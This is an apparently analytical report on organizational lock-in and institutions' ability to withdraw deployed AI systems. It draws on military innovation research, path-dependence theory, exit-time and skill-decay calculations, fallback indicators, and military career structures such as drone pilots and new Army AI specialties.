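# Organizational lock-in and the ability to withdraw a deployed AI system

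## How institutions come to depend on a technology

Organizational lock-in occurs when an institution keeps a system it would not choose again, because leaving has become too costly or too slow. An administrator can switch off most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in minutes by closing accounts or shutting down servers, but the institution may still be unable to give the system up.

When an institution shuts down an AI system, the work the system did still has to be done. Suppose an intelligence unit once employed forty analysts to read satellite images, and now employs ten who check what an image-recognition system flags. If the system turns out to miss a certain kind of vehicle, the commander can shut it down within hours. But the images keep arriving, and the unit now needs thirty more people who can read them. The school that used to train such people may now teach the software instead.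 The exit time is the interval between the order to withdraw the system and the day the unit does its work acceptably without it, and it may last months. It depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that can do the work if the system stops.

Research on armed services is a good source on how institutions come to depend on a technology. Historians and political scientists have spent decades studying how services adopt new technologies and who inside them objects. General research on organizations is less useful here. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) lists resistance, failure and "de-adoption" among the subjects that research leaves out.

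### Why adoption means reorganizing

Military innovation is a major change in how an armed service fights. It involves the service's organization and doctrine (its official teaching on how its forces fight and work) as well as its equipment, so buying a better radio does not qualify. Under the political scientist Stephen Rosen's definition, which Haelig (2017) summarizes in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, a change must alter the operating concepts of a combat arm, such as the infantry, or its relation to another arm. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo 2021) defines innovation as the creation of a new capability, which exists both in a service's units and equipment and in its doctrine. For example, a service organizes, equips and trains an air wing quite differently for strategic bombing than for supporting troops on the ground. While building a new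 capability, the service also downgrades or abandons older ones, which are often the most likely fallback.

Aircraft carriers illustrate the gap between owning a technology and fighting with it. After the Second World War, carriers spread at a different rate from the practice of carrier warfare, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Given the money and reorganization that carrier warfare required, most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

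Haelig counts four main schools of thought on why military services innovate. They attribute innovation to pressure from civilian leaders, competition within a service, competition between services, or culture. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He tested organization theory, which predicts that services will protect their routines, against balance-of-power theory, which predicts that outside threats will lead civilian leaders to intervene and push for change. Balance-of-power theory proved more useful.

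Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) examines contests among officers within a military service over how to fight. Rosen argues that in peacetime, senior officers establish a new way of war by opening promotion paths to junior officers who practise it. According to the summary of his argument in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), this process often takes decades.

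In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz explains who is able to adopt an innovation once it exists. His adoption-capacity theory holds that adopters need the money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capacity to change recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required comparatively little reorganization. Suicide bombing mainly required organizational change, which is why, in Horowitz's account, al-Qaeda adopted it but older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

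No one has settled which explanation is best. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, gave up the search for a single cause and combined several into a framework. The differences matter for withdrawal because each explanation implies that different people would have to act. On Posen's view, a service will probably need outside pressure before it gives up a system it has organized itself around. On Rosen's, people inside the service would have to overcome opposition from officers whose careers advanced with the system.

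Horowitz's distinction between the money and the organizational change that a technology requires is the most useful of these ideas for judging how hard a system will be to leave. Money already spent is gone whether or not the institution keeps the system, but an institution that reorganized to adopt a system has to reorganize again to leave it. A very expensive weapon that changed little about recruiting or training may therefore be easier to drop than cheap software that changed both. Horowitz's naval history contains a hint of this. When Britain's *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete, newer naval powers such as Germany could gain on Britain partly because they had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon.

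Armed services also have a particular reason to hold on to a settled way of working. *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that services spend years without any reliable test of whether their methods work, and then face one in which mistakes can be catastrophic. A doctrine that everyone knows helps prevent confusion, so on the eve of war even a poor doctrine may look better than none. The notes cite the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that improved weapons meet little resistance, but their implications for doctrine, tactics and organization meet a great deal. The notes are about resistance to new ideas, but once a service has rewritten its doctrine around an AI system, that system is the settled way of working, and the same caution should make the service reluctant to withdraw it.

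### Increasing returns and the Collingridge dilemma

Economists and political scientists use the term path dependence for processes in which early events, even accidental ones, keep shaping the outcome after the original reasons for them are gone. A common cause is increasing returns, where each new user of an option makes it more valuable to the others.

In an invented example, twenty offices in an army need a mapping tool. Tool A is worth 8 points to an office that uses it alone, and tool B is worth 10. Either tool gains 1 point for every other office that uses it, because those offices can exchange maps and lend each other staff. Tool A comes out a year earlier, and four offices adopt it. When B arrives, the fifth office compares 8 + 4 = 12 points for A with 10 for B and picks A. The rest pick A for the same reason, and each office now gets 8 + 19 = 27 points. If they all switched to B,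 each would get 10 + 19 = 29, but an office that switches alone drops to 10.

Suppose that auditors find a fault in A that takes 5 points from every user. In the first year, when four offices used A, the fault would have left each with 8 + 3 − 5 = 6 points, and each would have moved to B as soon as it came out. With twenty offices on A, each still gets 22 points and stays. A fault would have to take more than 17 points from each office before any of them would leave by itself.

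In an army, unlike a market, a general can order all twenty offices to move on the same day, which removes the coordination problem. The army must still retrain people, convert files, and put up with poor work in the meantime, and someone must be willing to give the order. Where a system spans several services, or allies and contractors, there may be no one with authority over all of them. According to the MIT notes, innovations that straddle the boundaries between services will probably have an extremely hard time, and withdrawals that straddle them would presumably be at least as hard.

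In the example, everyone knew from the start what the tools were worth. Real institutions do not, and the British historian of science David Collingridge described that ignorance as half of a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know its harms well enough to see what to change. By the time the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge is quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). He used the car as an illustration. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have predicted the air pollution that would later make change desirable.

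Widespread use reveals a technology's effects but also makes the technology harder to withdraw. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only when people deploy a technology at scale and adjust their behavior around it. Those adjustments also create groups with an interest in keeping the technology. An institution that waits for operational experience before deciding whether an AI system is safe therefore loses some of its ability to act on what it learns.

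The article argues that the past forty years refute the strict form of the dilemma, in which no technology can be controlled. Regulators were late to act on car exhaust, but they were able to clean it up because the way it causes harm was well understood. Civil aviation became very safe despite its complex failures because engineers built in redundant layers of protection and a limited number of competent operators ran standardized equipment. Control has been less successful where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. AI models that people use for almost any office task seem to fit both descriptions.

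Uncertainty also tends to favor keeping a technology in use. In fisheries, nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear, and Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that political pressure leads managers to resolve that doubt optimistically and allow more fishing. If a whole headquarters used an AI system every day, its managers would be similarly inclined to read an ambiguous incident report about it optimistically.

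The dilemma concerns societies trying to control whole technologies. It should constrain a single institution less, because the institution has more direct authority over a system it uses. The institution can also choose how far to reorganize before the evidence is available, which a society with a million car buyers could hardly do.

### What the research on innovation leaves out

Scholars of military innovation mostly study why services adopt new ways of fighting, and they have drawn their cases from successes. Adam Grissom wrote in a 2006 review of the field, quoted by Kuo, that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations". Some later scholars included effectiveness in their definition of innovation, which ruled out harmful innovations by definition. Rosen did look for failures, but he reported that an extensive search had found no clear-cut case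 of a bad innovation in the US military, and that the mistakes he found were all failures to innovate.

That result is surprising, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It may reflect something about the US services, or just as easily where Rosen drew the line between a bad innovation and a good one badly carried out. Kuo, who argues that some innovations weaken the services that make them, knew of only two published studies in political science with an explicit theory of innovation's negative consequences. Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble*, a 2026 dissertation on innovations that services later rejected, observes that most accounts stop at adoption.

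Some work does follow an innovation long after its adoption. Isegoria's *When Failure Thrives* (2025), a blog extract from a 2015 Army Press study by Marc DeVore, describes the drill and the oblique battle formation that Frederick the Great introduced in Prussia. Both were revolutionary in the mid-eighteenth century. Within a generation of Frederick's death, they had become a liability against the new armies of the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, and Prussia was too slow to respond.

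Applying this research to reversal therefore relies partly on inference, mainly that what makes a change hard to adopt also makes it hard to undo. This is plausible, but withdrawal could be easier than it implies, because a service going back to an older method already knows that the method works and may still employ people who have used it. That advantage shrinks every year, and how fast it shrinks probably matters more than anything in the theories of adoption.

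### Which AI systems, and how deeply they embed

The term "AI" covers very different systems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) urge researchers and officials to name the system they mean, because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. They sort military AI into decision support, weapons, support for operations, and administration, and describe the problems each raises. How hard each would be to remove is a separate question. Horowitz's concept of organizational cost gives a rough way to estimate this for four kinds of system that institutions now use or may soon use.

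Analysis and targeting platforms probably become the most deeply embedded. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the examples in Wood and colleagues, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-identification signals and social media. Its models pick out objects and extract intelligence from text, and according to the company, users can set their own rules for automatic alerts. Each feed and alert rule slightly changes how the organization works, and staff who plan around the combined picture may stop maintaining the separate ones. Clearview AI's face-recognition system also counts as decision support, but an analyst simply submits a photograph and gets possible matches back, so a unit that drops it loses one service and can carry on the rest of its work unchanged. Decision support does not always need machine learning. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s,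 many of them built on hand-written decision trees, and an older tool that still runs can be part of the fallback.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, spread across many different tasks. The same model may draft reports, prepare briefings and answer plain-language questions inside another company's platform. Replacing it with another AI system may be fairly easy if the new model accepts the same inputs. Withdrawing it fully, by returning its work to people or simpler tools, is likely to be much harder because its uses are small and numerous, and quite possibly nobody has a list of them.

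Autonomous weapons vary most in how much a military service depends on their AI. Some munitions use AI only for "last mile" targeting, to finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. A service that removes this function still has the munition and the operator, although more attacks will fail where the enemy jams radio links. But if one person directs a swarm of dozens of drones that coordinate among themselves, a service that removes the software has no spare pilots to fly them one by one and can no longer use the tactics it built on the swarm.

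Agencies can come to depend heavily on administrative decision systems, which sort personnel files, applications or benefit claims, even though these systems look the least dramatic and need little special hardware. Once software handles most cases, an agency has reason to cut the staff who used to decide them and to accept more cases than the remaining staff could process by hand. People outside the agency also depend on the output, so a sudden shutdown would leave benefit claims unpaid.

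## Testing whether a system can still be withdrawn

An institution can usually reduce its reliance on an AI system far more easily than end it. To judge whether a system can still be withdrawn, an assessor has to specify the kind of withdrawal, how long it would take, and how much work would go undone in the meantime.

### Levels of withdrawal

The intelligence unit that reads satellite images with recognition software could step back from that software at six levels.

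| Level | What the unit does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Goes back to the previous release of the recognition model | A stored copy that still runs |
| Restrict some uses | Stops relying on the model for the vehicle it misses | A way to pick out the affected images, and people to read them |
| Replace the model | Puts another developer's model into the same software | A substitute that accepts the same inputs and has passed the unit's tests |
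| Replace the platform | Moves its image feeds, alert rules and records to another company's software | Data it can export, and staff who can rebuild the connections |
| Return to people or simpler tools | Has analysts read the images | Enough trained analysts, with equipment and procedures |
| End the activity | Stops watching the area | Permission to leave the work undone |

Switching to a new model or platform is replacement, because another AI system takes over. Full withdrawal means returning the work to people or simpler tools. An institution may be able to replace a system but not fully withdraw it. The unit might swap one recognition model for another within a week, yet have only ten of the forty analysts it would need to do the work without one.

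The fault determines how far down the table the institution has to go. If the latest update caused the problem, it can return to the previous version. If every available model misses the same camouflaged vehicle, changing suppliers won't help, and the unit has to restrict its use of the software or read the images itself. An institution that has prepared only to replace its system is ready for a supplier's bankruptcy but not for a fault that every available model shares.

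Even replacing a system can be a large job. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on control over AI, that leaving a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing the services that manage identity and monitoring, rebuilding fine-tuned models, and training staff on the new system. The European Central Bank reported in February 2025 that banks would find it difficult or impossible to change supplier for 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced. Of those functions, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. The figures come from the banks' own registers and cover all outsourcing, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

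Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers financial firms a shorter classification. A firm's dependence on an AI component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI process, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. Combining these classes with the importance of the service gives four tiers, the most dangerous being irreducible dependence in critical services. In one hypothetical example, a bank replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The dependence is irreducible if the bank has scrapped the old software and has no other way to monitor payments. In another, a firm uses a customer-service chatbot but still runs a staffed call centre. That dependence is degradable, but it moves toward irreducible if the firm cuts the call centre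 below the size the fallback requires.

The call centre shows why a documented fallback is weak evidence that a system can be withdrawn. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the institution has let the manual process lapse, even if its risk register lists the fallback. Legal compliance does not prove that a system can be withdrawn either. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, finds that existing rules on emergency operations, incident response and recovery do not require an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI.

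The assessor is looking for what Tran calls "retained option value", the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. Tran's options closely match the levels above, from modifying a system to ending an application while keeping the underlying service going. An option counts as feasible only for a stated decision, standard of service, budget and deadline. Good evidence includes a migration that the institution has tested, a funded continuity plan, and staff who have kept the expertise. A list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate is weaker evidence.

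Someone must also be able to use the option to withdraw a system. Tran imagines two hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. The second could easily switch to another system, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. The first hospital would pass an assessment that checked only the committee's powers, and the second would pass one that checked only the technology.

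### Estimating exit time

Some steps in a withdrawal have to wait for others, while some can run at the same time. The exit time is therefore the total time for the slowest chain of dependent steps.

Suppose an agency decides to replace a model that handles its case files. It needs 1 month to list every place where staff use the model, 3 months to certify a substitute, 2 months to rebuild its workflows and 1 month to retrain staff. Each step depends on the one before, so together they take 7 months. The agency must also change its contract, which takes 4 months, but its lawyers can start on the first day and finish during the technical work, so this adds nothing to the exit time.

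Negotiating the contract faster would not save the agency any time. Certifying a substitute in advance would shorten the chain from 7 months to 4, the same as the contract. To get below 4 months, the agency would have to shorten both.

Estimates like this are more likely to be too short than too long. Two steps that look parallel may need the same few engineers. The inventory may also be incomplete because, as Shelby points out, vendors build AI into their products and project teams add it to workflows without entering it in any register. An institution can improve its estimate by carrying out one of the steps and timing it. It can also compare the estimate with some real durations, including those from the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, which a later section covers.

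The longest sequence of steps in a full withdrawal will often include recruiting and training people. Until the new people are ready, existing staff have to do the work, and their own skills may be fading. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) calculate how much skill staff need when an automated checker fails and they must catch errors themselves. Suppose the task needs a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start at 1 drop to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before help arrives. To stay at 1 or above, they have to start at 1 / 0.9³, about 1.37. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to have an effect, the institution needs 1 / q^(L−1) times the required level when the failure begins. It needs less if doing the work by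 hand keeps people in practice, or if new staff are already being trained.

Whether a given exit time is acceptable depends on the fault. Seven months may be fine for software that sometimes misfiles a letter, but not for software that misidentifies targets. The institution also has to notice the fault before it can order a withdrawal. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering every application on time while its scores become less accurate for a new group of customers. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running would miss this. Shelby recommends checking the outputs against known cases and deciding in advance how bad they must be before the firm treats the system as failed.

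### When to stop at once

If an institution cannot withdraw a faulty system as quickly as the fault requires, it can either keep the system running until the withdrawal is complete or stop using it immediately and rely on whatever fallback it has.

A simple rule compares the two. Let h be the harm that continued use causes each month, and s the monthly loss if the work stops entirely, measured in the same units. Let f be the share of the work that the fallback covers, from 0 to 1. Let w be the weight the decision-maker gives the harm, which is 1 if it counts all of it and less if some falls on people whose losses it does not fully count. A month of continued use then costs the decision-maker w × h. A month without the system costs s × (1 − f), since the fallback saves the share f of what would otherwise go undone. Stopping at once is better when

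w × h > s × (1 − f).

Suppose s = 5 and w = 1. With no fallback, the institution should stop using the system only if h exceeds 5. If a fallback covers 80% of the work (f = 0.8), the threshold falls to 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the system causes harm of 2 a month, an institution with the fallback stops using it, while one without a fallback keeps running a system it knows to be harmful, and on these numbers it is right to do so.

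A longer exit increases each institution's loss but does not change this choice, because the harm and the unfinished work both build up month by month. Over a seven-month exit, the institution with no fallback accepts harm of 14, and the one with a fallback loses 7 in unfinished work.

An institution with a good fallback may still keep a harmful system running if the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the institution with f = 0.8 gives the harm a weight of only 0.25, because most of it falls on people such as benefit claimants. Its threshold rises from 1 to 4, so at h = 2 it keeps the system running even though it would lose little by stopping. It also has less reason to maintain a fallback. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization that bears all the harm from missed errors keeps enough skill for its staff to catch 50% of them when the automated checker first fails, while one that bears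 only 30% of the harm keeps enough to catch 23%.

Estimating f takes some judgment. The intelligence unit has ten of the forty analysts it needs, which suggests f is about 0.25. If those ten can pick out the most important images and read them first, they may save more than a quarter of the value. But f could fall as they tire and the backlog grows.

The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice, including that nobody knows h exactly. An institution can use its average estimate of h, which sometimes means stopping a system that may turn out to be nearly harmless. If h is equally likely to be 0.5 or 6, the average is 3.25, well above the threshold of 1 for an institution with a good fallback and w = 1. But managers who want to keep the system can pick a low estimate.

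Catastrophic harm is a bigger difficulty because a monthly average can hide it. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that a tiny risk per action adds up when a system acts often. If each action independently has a chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 100,000 and the system takes 10,000 actions a month, that chance is about 9.5% a month. If the institution could not recover from the loss, setting a fixed limit on the risk makes more sense than weighing the risk against a backlog.

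An armed service that stops using a system may be at a disadvantage against an adversary that keeps a similar one, so s depends partly on what the adversary does. The service may be unable to observe this, and officers who want to keep the system can easily exaggerate it.

### Indicators an institution can observe

The quality of the fallback is hard to see while the AI system works, because nobody is using the fallback. Four indicators give some idea of its condition: the share of actions that the AI starts, how often staff override the AI, the date of the last exercise without it, and the number of staff who can do the work unaided.

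The first two appear in a theoretical paper by Shu and Wei. They suggest measuring what fraction of deployments, repairs and changes to access rights AI tools initiate in software operations, and how often people overrule those tools. They predict that where organizations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority, the AI will initiate a growing share of actions, people will intervene less, and the organization's procedures for handling exceptions will fall out of use.

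A low override rate may mean that the system is rarely wrong or that staff have stopped checking its outputs. One way to find out which is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the staff catch.

An exercise without the system tests more of the fallback at once, including whether passwords still work and whether anyone can find the old forms. Some safety rules already require regular practice. Gan and Gan note that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and that those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Encouraging practice without recording it achieves less. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often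 they did. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that armed forces regularly rotate operators through work without AI and report their unaided performance as a measure of readiness, alongside the condition of equipment.

To measure unaided ability, Gan and Gan would test the same people with and without the tool, on new cases that include planted errors. The tester has to count false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A standard formula combines the two:

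d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and a higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. In their illustration, staff with a false-alarm rate of 5% catch 91.1% of errors with the automated checker and 50.0% without it. Their d′ is 2.99 with the checker and 1.65 without. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so it would easily reveal a gap of that size. It would not detect the skill that staff lose from one period to the next, which takes more cases or longer intervals.

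Good performance with a tool is weak evidence of good performance without it, so an assessor who looks only at current performance may choose the organization with the worse fallback. Gan and Gan simulated organizations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. With the weakest checker, staff keep practising, and they catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, the organization stops routine practice because it no longer seems worthwhile, and staff catch 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails.

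*When Not to Automate* (2026) scores how badly an organization would cope with losing the system that performs a given role. Half the score depends on whether a manual backup exists and half on how long the organization can tolerate an interruption. A role with no backup and a tolerance of one hour scores about 0.84, while one with a backup and a tolerance of 48 hours scores 0.15. A separate score divides the cost of bringing back human oversight by €500,000, up to a maximum of 1. Both scores are easy to calculate, but the first doesn't reflect whether or how recently staff have practised using the backup, so it would be useful to add the date of the last exercise.

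All of these measures were proposed in 2026, and none has been tested as a predictor of how a real withdrawal would go. Gan and Gan say that theirs are not a validated checklist, and Shelby acknowledges that the boundaries between the four tiers are asserted rather than calibrated. Tran searched national indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and found none that directly measured whether institutions could leave the systems they use. For now, an exercise that returns real work to people for a week is probably better evidence than any score, although it costs money and disrupts the work.

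### Lock-in or the best system available?

An institution with a long exit time may still be right to keep its system. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) raises this objection to theories of lock-in in general. It distinguishes three situations. A past choice may persist because it was as good as any other. It may turn out to be worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known at the time. Or people may stay with an inferior choice even though they could identify a better one and switching would be worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis call only this last kind of error "remediable" and think it is rare in markets.

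They treat the cost of switching as real, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. In the earlier example of twenty offices that share a mapping tool, moving from tool A to tool B would gain 40 points in total. If retraining and converting files cost more than that, the army should stay with A.

Their evidence includes the contest between the Betamax and VHS video recorder formats, which other writers had used as an example of lock-in to an inferior product. Betamax reached American shops about two years earlier, but this lead did not lock buyers in, and they soon moved to VHS because its tapes recorded for longer. By the same reasoning, a headquarters that keeps its AI system year after year may simply have found nothing better.

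The objection is weaker for public institutions. In a market, someone can make money by helping people switch away from a bad choice. Liebowitz and Margolis limit most of their argument to markets in a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence* (1998). They accept that where the state or the military controls the proceeds, there may be no workable deal that lets people move to something better, and poor solutions may last.

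Other scholars reply that lock-in matters even when nobody has made a remediable error. The economic historian Puffert, in an article also titled *Path Dependence*, makes a point close to Collingridge's: people often commit themselves before they know how the alternatives will turn out. Puffert adds that the outcome may be efficient overall and still create winners and losers. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, define lock-in as a loss of flexibility, which can set in while the organization is still doing well. The damage comes later, if circumstances change and the organization cannot respond. An AI system can therefore be the best one available and still be impossible to withdraw if a fault later appears.

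To tell lock-in from a sound choice, an institution can start with a trial. It gives a sample of real work to people, a simpler tool or a competing system, and compares the results with the current system's, including the harm each option causes. If the current system does best, the institution would choose it again, so keeping it is not lock-in. The institution may still want to be able to withdraw the system faster, as insurance, and a later section considers what that costs.

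If the current system loses the trial, the next step is to compare the losses from leaving with the benefits, giving harm to outsiders its full weight of 1. In the earlier example, at h = 2, the institution with no fallback would lose more by stopping at once than by carrying on. It is locked in, but any avoidable mistake came earlier, when it let its fallback go. The institution with f = 0.8 and w = 0.25 also carries on, but stopping is clearly better once the harm to outsiders counts in full. This error can be corrected by making the institution answer for the harm or by giving the decision to someone who will count it.

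Records of past decisions also help show whether an institution can still withdraw a system. Tran argues that an institution can keep a system after a review and still be able to correct itself, as long as it documents its reasons and safeguards and can reopen the decision. Cancelling a system does not prove that the institution can act on safety evidence, since a budget cut or a change in price may have prompted the cancellation.

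Such judgments are hard even with long hindsight. Britain's railways kept using small coal wagons after other countries had moved to larger ones. Puffert regards the wagons as a strong example of inefficiency, while Liebowitz and Margolis cite research that found them well suited to British conditions. People inside an institution, with only a few months of incident reports and their own jobs at stake, will find it even harder to agree on why a system is still in use. This is a good reason to run the trial before anyone has found a serious fault.

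## Careers built around the system

People find it hard to judge a system fairly when their own promotion depends on it. In an armed service, that dependence can take decades to build up and about as long to undo, because the service promotes its senior officers from among its own junior officers.

### How a promotion path secures a change

Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* that successful peacetime military innovation starts when respected senior officers notice a lasting change in the conditions they may have to fight in. They develop a new theory of victory, an account of how their service would win the next war, and turn it into tasks that units must learn. They then open promotion paths to the junior officers who perform those tasks. Once these officers reach the top, they help choose their successors, so the change no longer depends on its founders.

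US naval aviation followed this course between the world wars. The United States had commitments across the Pacific but poor intelligence about the Japanese navy, so officers used war games to explore a future war long before they had the ships to test their ideas. One new task was to launch and recover large groups of aircraft quickly. Joseph Reeves, who commanded the battle fleet's aircraft from 1925, practised this on the Navy's first carrier, the *Langley*.

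Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, worked to make aviation part of officers' careers. Most pilots were too junior to command a carrier, and most captains could not fly. A course shorter than pilot training let senior officers qualify as aviation observers, and both Moffett and Reeves took it. In 1926 Congress reserved carrier command for qualified pilots and observers, which gave ambitious captains a reason to learn about aircraft. Ernest King qualified as a pilot in 1927 at 48, took command of the carrier *Lexington* three years later, and led the Navy during the Second World War.

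Rosen contrasts this with two failures, British carrier aviation and US Army counterinsurgency. Both had outside support but no lasting promotion path. President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for guerrilla wars, and the Army nominally complied, but counterinsurgency posts did little to advance officers' careers. Rosen concludes that civilians can speed up an innovation but rarely create a durable one, because they do not control promotions within the service.

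### Why the path is slow to reverse

Officers who are promoted for working with an AI system owe their rank to it. Suppose a service promotes intelligence officers for running units built around image-recognition software. Fifteen years later, some of those officers lead the intelligence branch and sit on its promotion boards. If an analyst reports a serious fault in the software, the report goes to people who earned their reputations with it. Even if they are honest, they may prefer to patch the software rather than withdraw it, because they know it well and have seen it succeed.

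Meanwhile, officers who are good at reading images unaided are passed over for the best posts. Some retrain, some leave, and the rest are no longer promoted. The service then lacks both analysts and people senior enough to run a school for them, write their procedures and argue for their budget.

Building such a path takes a long time. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, reports that past military innovations needed at least a decade to overcome resistance, and that their leaders often stayed in post far longer than the usual two to four years, including Moffett, who had twelve.

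Rebuilding an abandoned specialty can take longer still. A US officer typically becomes a major after about 10 years, a lieutenant colonel after 16 and a colonel after 22. Suppose a service stops taking new officers into the older specialty in 2026 and starts again in 2034. It gets new lieutenants immediately, but the eight missing year groups leave a gap that moves up the ranks. From 2042 through 2049, nobody who joined the specialty as a lieutenant will reach the usual point for promotion to lieutenant colonel, so the shortage of senior officers begins eight years after the service reopens the specialty.

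A contract is quicker to change. The agency in the earlier example needed four months, and a new supplier can hire experienced engineers from its competitors. A service can seldom hire experienced officers. One exception came in June 2025, when the US Army commissioned several technology executives, from companies such as Meta and Palantir, directly as lieutenant colonels in the reserves, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). Direct commissioning works for skills that civilians practise, but not for skills such as artillery observation, which no company teaches. A service can also recall retired officers or transfer people from neighboring specialties, which helps most in the first few years.

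### The Air Force's drone pilots

The US Air Force's drone pilots offer a partial test of whether a new career field produces powerful advocates. The drones are not AI systems, since crews fly them remotely, but they required a new kind of officer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed those officers' careers for years.

Until 2010 the Air Force borrowed all its drone pilots from crewed aircraft. Air Force officials told GAO that commanders had generally sent their less competitive pilots. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that between 2006 and 2012, drone pilots had lower promotion rates than the average for other pilots in 20 of 24 promotion boards. In the defense act for fiscal 2013, Congress demanded the reasons for these "persistently lower" rates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Survey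 of RPA Manning*. GAO's 2014 audit, *Air Force*, found that the service had not analyzed what affected drone pilots' promotions.

In 2010 the Air Force created a career field for officers who train to fly only drones. By December 2013 it had 249 of them, or 18% of its drone pilots. Six years later it had 1,127, or 64%, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). Promotions to the middle ranks improved over the same period, and officials gave the credit to the new field, which they said had produced stronger candidates. The 2019 audit includes these results:

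| Promotion | Year | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain to major | 2014 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 189 of 201 (94%) |
| Major to lieutenant colonel | 2017 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 of 90 (83%) |
| Lieutenant colonel to colonel | 2016 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 32 of 51 (63%) |

Fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible for colonel each year, so one or two more promotions would have changed the promotion rate a lot. The field was too young to have produced its own candidates. An officer who entered it as a lieutenant in 2010 would normally come up for colonel in about 2032. But drone pilots also had fewer of the staff jobs that prepare officers for senior rank. In fiscal 2018, 83 such posts required a drone pilot and 330 required a fighter pilot.

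By 2019, the drone field had produced over a thousand practitioners but hardly any senior advocates. The Air Force still came to depend on drones. Its requirement for drone pilots rose from 1,366 to 2,404 between fiscal 2013 and 2018, while its requirement for fighter pilots barely changed. Much of the pressure came from the people who used the drones' pictures and strikes. In 2016 the general in charge of Air Combat Command told senators about "an insatiable demand" for drone forces. An assessor therefore can't assume that a system would be easy to withdraw because its specialists hold low ranks.

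The Air Force retired the Predator attack drone in 2018 but replaced it with the larger Reaper, which kept the pilots' specialty intact. The service has not tried to give up drones altogether, so nobody knows how hard drone pilots would resist.

### AI careers in 2026

By December 2026 the US armed services had announced many more careers in AI and robotics than they had visibly filled.

The Army created a specialty for AI officers, 49B, on October 31, 2025. Its members receive graduate-level training and then build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The first volunteers were due to change specialty by October 1, 2026, and to finish their transition over the following year. When DefenseScoop reported on the plan, it was unclear how many officers the Army wanted.

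The Army has ten robotics technicians. They are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. They graduated on October 2, 2026, after a 19-week course that included coding and building a robotic system in field conditions (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). In the same week, more than 600 soldiers moved into a new space specialty. The Army had been preparing the robotics job since 2024 (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). On October 1, the acting Army secretary ordered posts for these technicians in "all applicable Army units", but each post will stay empty until someone trains for it.

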